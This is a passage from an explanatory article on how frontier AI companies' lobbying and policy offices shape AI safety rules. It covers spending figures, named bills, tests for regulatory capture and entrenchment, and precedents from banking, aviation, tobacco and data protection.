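# How the policy offices of frontier AI companies shape AI safety regulation

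## What lab policy offices do and how influence on a rule is judged

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A lab's policy office, which many companies call government affairs, is made up of the staff and hired firms that deal with lawmakers and officials on its behalf. The policy offices of the younger companies are new. OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024, around the time legislatures in the United States and Europe began writing safety rules for frontier models.

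Observers disagree about how this work affects the rules. Some critics think lobbying weakens and narrows safety law. Others worry that the big labs welcome demanding rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The companies and some lawmakers answer that policy staff bring technical knowledge that legislatures lack, which sometimes improves the rules.

Most of the argument concerns a handful of laws and bills:

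- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- SB 53, California's second attempt, became law in September 2025. It obliges large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act covers similar ground. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards.
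- The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress that would regulate frontier AI at the federal level.
- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. It puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, and a code of practice describes how to meet them.

### The channels of influence

In direct lobbying, company staff meet legislators, their aides and agency officials to argue for or against particular provisions. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a US federal law, requires lobbyists and their employers to register and to report their spending and the topics they lobbied on every quarter. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress between April and June 2026, as well as officials at the White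 House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. They discussed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, but also Pentagon procurement, money for an Energy Department programme and AI in health care.

A quarter earlier, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found that the dispute featured heavily in the company's list of lobbying topics. OpenAI's filing for the same months listed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Safety rules are therefore one item among many, and the filings don't show how much was spent on each. A lab's lobbying total overstates what it spent on safety law by an unknown amount.

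Labs also pay outside lobbying firms, which have contacts that a young company lacks. The legislative data service Legis1 counted $620,000 in fees from Anthropic to one firm, Aquia Group, between March 2023 and late 2025, plus smaller sums to two others. OpenAI went from three contract lobbyists in 2023 to 15 in 2024, including former US senator Norm Coleman, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

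Washington firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work across all clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The analysts searched filings for keywords ranging from "large language model" to "robotics" and "autonomous vehicles". The total may include fees for work unrelated to AI, because some filings listed several issues. It also includes spending by the labs' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, and a songwriters' group spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did.

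Trade associations lobby for many companies at once, which lets a member support a position without putting its name to it. In the second quarter of 2026, the technology associations TechNet and NetChoice spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively on federal lobbying, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The Data Center Coalition reported $420,000 for the first quarter, more than three times what it reported a year earlier.

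A comment filing is a written submission to a public body that has asked for views on a rule or policy. The agency usually places it in a docket, the public file on that proposal. Comment filings are unusually good evidence because they preserve what a company asked for in its own words, while most meetings leave no comparable record.

Policy staff also draft legislation. A company's lawyers may offer a legislator a definition, an exemption or a whole model bill, and an office with two or three overworked aides may be glad to have it. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists drafting legislative proposals among the main uses of lobbying money. Issue One says Meta tried to get language into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry legal immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics,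 so this is an opponent's account, and it describes an attempt rather than a result.

Policy offices hire people who know how a particular committee or agency works. According to Legis1, at least three of the four in-house lobbyists in Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2025 had worked in Congress, one of them as chief of staff to a senior House Republican. OpenAI's global affairs department, which is much broader than its lobbying team, had 35 people in 2024 and expected to reach 50 by the end of that year.

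AI companies also spend money on elections. In April 2026, Anthropic registered a political action committee, which gives candidates money that employees contribute voluntarily, up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Far more money has gone to super PACs, which can raise and spend without limit, and to groups that hide their donors. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave these groups over $180 million before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

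### How much the labs spend

The labs spent very little on federal lobbying in 2023, and the steep rise in their spending came after 2024. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and, according to PowerMap (2026), a small research site, $1.76 million in 2024. PowerMap lists $280,000 for Anthropic in 2023. Quarterly reports collected by LegiList show Anthropic's spending rising from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $250,000 in the last, for a total of $720,000 that year.

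| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.1 million | nearly $3 million | $26.29 million | $13.10 million (Alphabet) |
| January to March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million | $7.1 million | $2.9 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million | $5.99 million | $3.57 million |

The exact first-quarter figures for the two labs come from *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026); Axios rounds them to $1.6 million and $1 million. Anthropic's second-quarter figure is nearly twenty times what it reported for the first quarter of 2024. Totals for Google vary because its parent company, Alphabet, files through several subsidiaries. Issue One added these filings together and got $5.3 million for the second quarter of 2026, compared with $3.57 million for Google alone.

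Meta and Google still have a much larger presence in Washington than OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two labs together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, a little over half of Meta's total, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists that quarter and Meta for 86, out of 324 across six companies (the others were Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). But Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, children's safety, trade and many other issues, so the comparison probably exaggerates their lead on AI safety rules, by an unknown amount.

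*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published on 21 October by POGO Investigates, the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, gives the best overview of July to September 2026. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Their total since the start of 2024 was about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because a 22% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO Investigates must be including other spending, perhaps from the reports of hired lobbying firms.

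Meta's lobbying spending barely changed, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure was the highest of any Big Tech firm that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI also grew, from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, Henshall (2024) reported in *TIME*. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues by February 2026. Federal totals do not include money spent on lobbying state governments. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York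 Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

Adding the labs' spending together also hides their disagreements. In 2025 OpenAI and Google supported a provision in Congress that would have barred most state regulation of AI, and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In Illinois in the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills. OpenAI's preferred bill, as Munis describes it, would have spared frontier developers liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill Anthropic supported would have required public safety plans and a system for reporting incidents. One company's spending may therefore partly cancel the other's. Because spending totals measure only effort, judging the labs' influence requires looking at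 the text of the rules.

### Three ways to change a clause

Take an invented clause:

> A developer that spends more than $100 million on training a model must have an outside body test it for dangerous capabilities before release. The penalty for a breach is up to $10 million.

Weakening a rule means reducing its requirements, penalties or enforcement. Replacing the outside test with a duty to publish a description of the company's own testing would weaken the clause. So would cutting the maximum penalty to $100,000, since a large lab could treat that as a minor expense. In both cases, the clause would still apply to the same companies.

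Narrowing a rule means it covers fewer developers, models, risks or harms. Raising the threshold from $100 million to $1 billion exempts most developers, while those still covered face the full duty. Defining "dangerous capabilities" as help with making biological weapons is a less noticeable way to narrow the clause. Every developer above the threshold still has to order a test, but the test no longer has to cover cyberattacks or anything else.

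Entrenchment occurs when a rule burdens rivals or newcomers more than it burdens established firms. Suppose an amendment deletes the $100 million threshold, so that the clause covers everyone, and requires testing by a licensed third-party evaluator (an outside body that checks a developer's models or safety practices), which typically charges $5 million per model. The rule is now stricter on paper, but a company with a billion-dollar training budget can easily afford the fee, while a startup that spent $3 million on its model can't afford to release it.

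A careful reader can find weakening and narrowing by comparing two drafts. Identifying entrenchment requires facts from outside the text, such as what compliance costs and who can afford it. The categories also overlap and sometimes conflict. For example, raising the threshold to $1 billion narrows the clause, but it also makes the rule less entrenching because it exempts the startups.

An edit that gets this label also isn't necessarily bad. If no outside body yet knows how to run the required test, companies can't comply with the original clause, and a weaker version that they can follow might protect the public better.

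### What a finding of influence needs

Suppose a bill contains a figure of $100 million in March. In May a lab writes to the sponsor asking for $500 million, and the June draft uses that figure. This establishes that the lab asked for the change and that the text changed. A finding of influence also requires showing that the text would have been different without the request. Universities may have asked for the same amount, the governor's staff may have threatened a veto of anything lower, or the sponsor may have been planning the change since April.

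Judging a company's influence on a rule requires knowing what the rule would have said without the company's effort, which nobody can observe. An earlier draft is usually used instead, but this can overstate or understate the influence. Sponsors often open with more than they expect to get. If this sponsor would have settled at $300 million anyway, the lab moved the threshold by $200 million, and comparing drafts would make its influence look twice as large. But sponsors also consult companies before they introduce a bill, and leave out provisions they expect to lose. In that case the March draft already reflects some of the lab's influence, and the comparison misses it. If a legislator decides not to introduce a bill, there are no drafts to compare.

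Influence is easier to establish when a statute repeats distinctive wording from a company's letter, because coincidence is unlikely. It also helps to know who else asked for the change and when, and whether the bill's sponsor has explained it. An amendment that grants a request within days, when only one company made it, is stronger evidence of influence than one that grants a popular request a year later.

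Influence falls well short of regulatory capture, in which an industry, through its own efforts, bends regulation away from the public interest and toward itself. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thought scholars made that accusation too easily. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), his chapter in a book he edited with David Moss, sets a standard for anyone alleging capture. They should first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that an opponent could show the claim to be wrong. They should then show that policy shifted away from that and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

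The first requirement is the hard one to meet for the invented clause. A critic has to explain why a $100 million threshold serves the public better than a $500 million one, perhaps with evidence that models between the two thresholds can do the kind of damage the law is meant to prevent. Without that explanation, the critic has shown only that a company got what it wanted, and companies are sometimes right. Carpenter and Moss also look for a repeated pattern, so a single amendment would not qualify as capture. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced the rule's benefit to the public but the rule is still worth having.

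By this standard, a match between a rule and a company's wishes also proves little. A lab may endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass and wants some of the credit. Or the rule and the company's position may have a common origin. Several labs were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required large developers to do so, and such a lab could support the requirement without having helped to shape it. Carpenter had made a related point in 2004 with a mathematical model of drug approval, in which a regulator with no bias toward industry still favours early entrants and larger firms because of how it learns about products and guards its reputation. An outsider who saw only the pattern of approvals could easily mistake it for capture.

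A lab's public opposition to a bill does not show that the lab failed to influence it. The lab can oppose the bill until it passes and still have won half the amendments it asked for.

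## The case that lab lobbying makes safety rules weaker and narrower

Critics who think lobbying weakens safety law start by arguing that labs have more reason to lobby than the public does. Suppose a testing rule would cost five labs $20 million a year each and save the American public $1 billion a year in avoided harm. The rule would be worth having, but each lab could spend several million dollars fighting it and still come out ahead. The average American would gain only about $3 a year, too little to prompt most people to write to a senator. Safety rules are also harder to defend because they work by preventing disasters, so the people they save don't know it and don't organise to support them.

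The lobbying figures are consistent with this argument. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. It also cites a finding that 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered that year were with the AI industry. The Washington count covers companies of every kind, including some of the labs' opponents, so it mostly shows how few of the lobbyists were hired by groups outside business.

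Critics add that officials depend on the labs for technical facts, and that the labs help decide which risks get discussed. They argue that this influence doesn't require corruption, and that it does little good that the founders of some labs set out to make AI safe. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums, and the investors and chip suppliers behind it expect a return, so in their view a lab that accepted costly rules on principle would fall behind. Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill on safety plans seems to count against this claim, though a critic can reply that such a bill would require little change from a company that already publishes its plans.

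### Who has the facts

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes in general terms how policymakers depend on industry. They know they lack expertise, so they ask those who have it, which in AI means dominant companies with a stake in the answer. The article concludes by warning against legislating in haste, because a hasty law may give more power to the companies it targets. People who want less regulation can therefore start from the same premises as people who want more.

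Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke with one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were American, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

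| Channel | What it covers | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and partnerships that tilt research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only the flattering ones | 9 |
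| Cultural capture through status | Deference to well-known executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, co-hosted events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Money came up less often than one might expect. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel at the time.

The interviews are most useful for their detail on how this dependence works. One expert, discussing information management, pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, gave Congress really helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer. An aide without their background would struggle to separate the two. The staffer also thought companies like to move an argument into the "technical weeds", and compared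 this to disputing a strategy with the military when the military produces all the statistics.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Some of their examples involved narrower rules, such as an exemption for particular companies, or a law that puts duties on the businesses deploying a model but not on its developer. Another interviewee feared that companies would be left to regulate themselves, which would make regulation weaker. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

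Yet most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion. In early 2024, no rules on general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States or Europe, so there was little to capture. The counts show how many interviewees, choosing from a list, thought a channel was important, but they don't measure how much it changed any rule. The study also excluded influence that benefits the public, so it could not have found that lobbying improves rules on balance.

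The interviewees also disagreed about what AI regulation is for. They named 14 different goals, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. This disagreement makes it harder to meet Carpenter's standard, which requires the accuser to define the public interest first.

### Who decides which risks count

Agenda-setting happens before anyone writes a bill. If lawmakers think of AI risk as mainly a matter of biological weapons, their bill will focus on biological weapons from the first draft, and no lobbyist has to ask them to remove anything else.

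One of Wei's interviewees said that companies hold workshops for policymakers to frame which harms deserve attention. Another, an AI ethics researcher, complained that the focus on AI that generates text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses ignored. Others had heard companies argue that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive" attack that portrays AI rules as bureaucracy and needless friction.

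Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count such tactics in news coverage. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology and ignoring existing law. Two people then read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025, in periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

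They found 249 instances in 89 of the 100 articles. About half the articles also contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Reuters articles from early 2025 averaged about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods.

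These numbers are less reliable than they look. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. Much of the material has little to do with safety rules, since two of the most frequent labels concerned companies breaking or stretching the law on matters such as copyright, privacy and antitrust. A government that repeats an industry argument also counts as an instance, even if officials have thought about the argument and believe it. Birhane and colleagues say their results can't link the tactics to regulatory outcomes. Their list is a good guide to what an investigator should look for, but weak evidence that lobbying has weakened or narrowed any particular duty.

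Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a more specific argument, about the labs' own safety work. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and efforts, mainly lobbying, to change what the law will be. They think safety testing can do the second job as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lab publishes a voluntary framework, promising extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous level of capability. It presents the tests as rigorous, so that the promise looks credible.
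2. When lawmakers propose binding duties, the lab says the science of testing is too young to write into law.
3. Governments, universities and the labs put money into improving the tests. This makes the voluntary frameworks more respectable, and the case for binding rules looks less urgent.

If this happened, it would be a clear case of weakening, because a promise would have replaced a duty. Yew and Judge support the second step with quotations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 letter about SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that public effort should go into maturing them. Yew and Judge also doubt that the frameworks burden the labs much, and quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its own framework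 would not alter current uses of its model Claude.

But the two claims about testing don't really contradict each other. A test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still too crude for a statute that courts will enforce for years. Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may protect people, and they don't identify a legislature that dropped a binding duty because of this argument. SB 53 later required large developers in California to publish a framework, which is evidence against a successful campaign to keep the frameworks voluntary, although each company still writes its own.

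One proposed example of narrowing is the exemption of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Google asked the EU in 2021 to put open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts free and open-source systems, except for certain uses such as those it classes as high-risk. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions to SB 1047. The EU exemption matches Google's request, but academics and small developers had their own reasons to want it, so the match is poor evidence that Google obtained it.

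*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares calls to wait for better science with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which denied the risks of their products and delayed regulation for years by disputing the evidence. As a warning sign in AI, it cites a policy article with 17 authors, five of whom had commercial ties that the article did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. An undisclosed interest is a good reason to check an argument, but it doesn't refute it. The tobacco comparison also fits only in part, because several labs' leaders have warned publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, which no cigarette company did. It is therefore more plausible that labs are delaying regulation than that they are denying the risks.

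### Evidence from finance and aviation

Older industries have a longer record of lobbying, and banking has an unusually clear case of a company's wording ending up in law. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, included a "push-out rule" for swaps, a type of derivative (a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a crop price). The rule required banks to move certain derivatives trades into separate affiliates without federal deposit insurance. According to *Congress's Rollback of the Dodd-Frank Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2015), it was meant to keep banks that traded swaps from receiving certain kinds of federal help, especially bailouts.

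In 2013 a House committee approved a bill to exempt broad categories of trades, with six of its 61 members voting against. The New York Times reported that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected recommendations from the bank Citigroup, according to Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013). Two paragraphs matched a draft by Citigroup and two other large banks almost word for word, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigned against the bill; lawmakers had made two words plural, according to NPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013).

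Three Democrats who had supported the bill in committee voted against it on the House floor after the press coverage. One of them, Daniel Kildee of Michigan, said nobody had told him where the language came from. The bill still passed, 292 to 122. It seemed to have little chance in the Senate, but in December 2014 Congress put its language into a $1.1 trillion spending bill, which the president signed. The law firm Davis Polk's *Swaps Pushout Provision Amended* explained that banks now had to push out only certain swaps tied to asset-backed securities.

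The amendment kept the duty but narrowed it to far fewer trades. The copied wording is about as strong as evidence of influence can be. It is less certain that the change hurt the public. Citigroup maintained that what it advocated was good for the whole financial system, and defenders of the amendment pointed out that it kept the rule for the kind of swap that had failed in 2008. Nick Allard, a veteran lobbyist, told NPR that it doesn't matter who wrote a bill's words, because the member who proposes them has to defend them. That defence holds only if the member has the time and knowledge to judge the text. Lee Drutman, who had worked on banking policy in Congress, described staff so overworked that lobbyists could supply the bill, the talking points and the co-sponsors as a package.

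*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) examines whether lobbying and risk go together across an industry by comparing mortgage lenders in the run-up to the financial crisis. Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage issues made bigger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending also grew faster, as did the share of loans they securitised (packaged for sale to investors). In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had expanded fastest. The lobbying lenders' shares did unusually badly when Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced its bailout, which those lenders were more likely to receive.

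An aggressive company might lobby hard and lend recklessly without one causing the other. To check this, the 2009 version of *A Fistful of Dollars* looked at lobbying on issues unrelated to mortgages, which should also have predicted risky lending if general aggressiveness explained the pattern. The results held up in this test, and again when the economists used differences between state laws. It is harder to rule out that lenders already planning risky loans had the most reason to lobby about mortgages. The study measured loans, not the wording of rules, so its results are consistent with lobbying that kept lending rules weak but don't identify any duty that lobbying weakened or narrowed.

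The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to do everything itself. A system it adopted in 2005 gave manufacturers much more control over choosing and managing those employees. Boeing's staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress restored the FAA's power to approve the individuals who act for it.

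This weakened enforcement, while the written safety standards for aircraft stayed the same. Critics of the labs see a parallel with developers that test their own models. But the crashes are poor evidence about lobbying in particular. The FAA had its own reasons to delegate, mainly a shortage of engineers. Manufacturers lobbied for a 2018 law that extended delegation, but it passed more than a year after the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software, and a more independent reviewer might have been deceived too.

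### Did the critics pick the failures?

Lobbying that ended badly is easier to find than lobbying that helped, because newspapers rarely report that a bank's draft fixed a muddled definition. Delegated certification looks terrible after two crashes, but it was also in place from 2009 to 2018, when America's big passenger airlines went more than nine years without a fatal accident. Someone who studied those years would have called delegation a success.

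Birhane's numbers show how much the choice of cases can matter. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves, but in 3% of the Reuters articles, which came from a systematic search. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second. Reuters may write little about lobbying, but a gap that large suggests that collecting striking examples makes the practice look more common than it is.

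Defenders of the critical view can fairly answer that Igan and colleagues compared lenders that lobbied a lot with lenders that lobbied less, rather than picking lenders because they had failed. The difference in risk existed before the crisis. This answers the objection for one industry, though the economists still chose to study a period that ended in a crash.

The known cases leave out harmless and helpful lobbying, but they also leave out successful lobbying that nobody noticed. The public knows about Citigroup's draft because reporters obtained it. Lobbyists had no duty to disclose what they wrote for lawmakers, and without the leak, readers would have assumed the committee wrote those 70 lines.

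Critics can add that some rules matter much more for safety than others. If company advice improves nine rules and guts a tenth that would have prevented a catastrophe, the public can still lose overall. This is a reason to worry about lobbying even if most of it is benign, but it doesn't show how often lobbying weakens a rule. Estimating that would require choosing a set of bills without regard to how they turned out and following each one from its first draft to its last.

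## The case that labs seek rules that shut out rivals

Some critics distrust a lab most when it asks for regulation, because they suspect it wants to entrench itself. They can be right even when nobody has weakened or narrowed the rule. Economists developed most of the theory behind this suspicion between 1971 and 1983.

### How a rule can help the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His argument starts from the government's power to compel people, which companies lack. He expected an industry with influence in government to seek control over who may enter its market rather than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it.

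Stigler pointed out that the US airline regulator had not let a single new carrier onto the main routes since its creation in 1938. Trucking was a better test of his theory, because railways could use the law there against a new competitor. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Comparing the states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where railways carried freight over longer distances, since trucks were less of a threat on those routes. Limits were also looser where farms had more trucks and where roads were better, so the railways weren't the only influence.

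A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defended a milder version of the argument, that rules which do some good can still favour big firms. For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a small company relatively more than a large one, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit.

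Stigler also noticed that small firms often have more influence over legislators than their sales would suggest. When the US government shared out rights to import cheap foreign oil in 1959, the smallest refiners got a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest got 3.8%.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a company might accept a cost to impose one on others. A company that cuts prices to ruin its rivals loses money first and may never recover it. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less, and it can immediately charge more or win their customers, even if none of them closes. The paper gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

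Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, which take that price as given. If buyers want the product as much as before, a small increase in costs raises the dominant firm's profit when:

> ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + e / (f × (1 − s)))

ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what a small rival pays to make one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities e and f are the percentages by which demand falls and the small rivals' output rises when the price goes up 1%. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, e is 1 and f is 2, the right-hand side is 0.44, so the firm gains from a rule that raises its average cost by less than 44 cents for every dollar it adds to a rival's cost of making one more unit.

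Much of the cost of an AI safety rule is fixed. A lab pays roughly the same to write a safety framework whether its model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so the framework doesn't raise the cost of serving one more user. A fixed cost hurts competition when it makes rivals close or keeps them from starting. Hviid and Olczak study this case in *Raising rivals fixed costs*; earlier theory had mostly left it out.

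Companies rarely win such rules alone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled that when he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, he was surprised to find some industry representatives afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who sold illegal alcohol and liked laws that closed the bars on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds. The think tank R Street adds that such an alliance need not be cynical, because people in an industry can share the campaigners' worries, though smaller firms still end up with the heavier burden.

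### A $10 million rule with and without a threshold

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, which is probably more than its entire profit, while a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1%.

Now suppose the legislature exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. The small developer then pays nothing, and the large one pays the same as before. The rule, which had favoured the large developer, now slightly favours the small one, although the duty hasn't changed.

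| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $510 million | 2% of revenue | 2% of revenue |
| $10 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |

The threshold doesn't help a rival with revenue of $510 million, which pays a share of revenue about twenty times the giant's. It also gives a company just below it a reason to stay there. If a developer earns a 10% profit on its sales, growing from $499 million to $501 million adds $200,000 in profit but $10 million in compliance costs. The developer would need revenue of about $599 million to be as well off as it was at $499 million. A legislature can soften this by phasing duties in or setting lighter ones for medium-sized firms.

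Whether $10 million keeps a newcomer out also depends on its other costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly anyway, because training one is very expensive and running it is cheap. A company that can raise $1 billion for training can probably find another $10 million for compliance, but the same bill could bankrupt a company that adapts existing models for hospitals. The risk of entrenchment is therefore greatest when a rule written for frontier developers also covers companies far behind them. Vipra and Korinek also warn that established developers may lobby to deter new ones.

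### Tobacco and data protection

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported the law. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The law restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than a famous one. It also required companies to get the agency's permission to sell a new product, unless they could show that it was substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007. Public health groups also campaigned for the law, so the case fits Yandle's theory well.

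The law's effect is harder to judge. Philip Morris still had about half the market a decade later, but it had held that share before the law, and nobody knows how much it would have lost otherwise. Its motives were also broader than the nickname suggests. In a 2005 article in *Tobacco Control*, public health researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone concluded from internal company documents that Philip Morris pursued regulation as part of an effort to repair its public image and improve its position in lawsuits. These aims were selfish, but they didn't depend on shutting out rivals.

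The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and gives better evidence about results. It resembles the first version of the $10 million rule because it covers small companies as well as large ones, with few exemptions. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook. The overall increase in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

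Rebecca Janßen and other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, and estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. These figures overstate the loss to users because they count little-used apps the same as popular ones. But the drop in new apps matters for the theory, since newcomers are the rivals an established company would most like to avoid.

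Google and Facebook had lobbied to soften the data protection law while the EU was writing it. A rule can therefore entrench companies that didn't want it, and market concentration after a law passes is weak evidence of who supported it. In the tobacco case, by contrast, the leading company clearly wanted the law, but the law's effect on competition is uncertain.

### Licensing and open models

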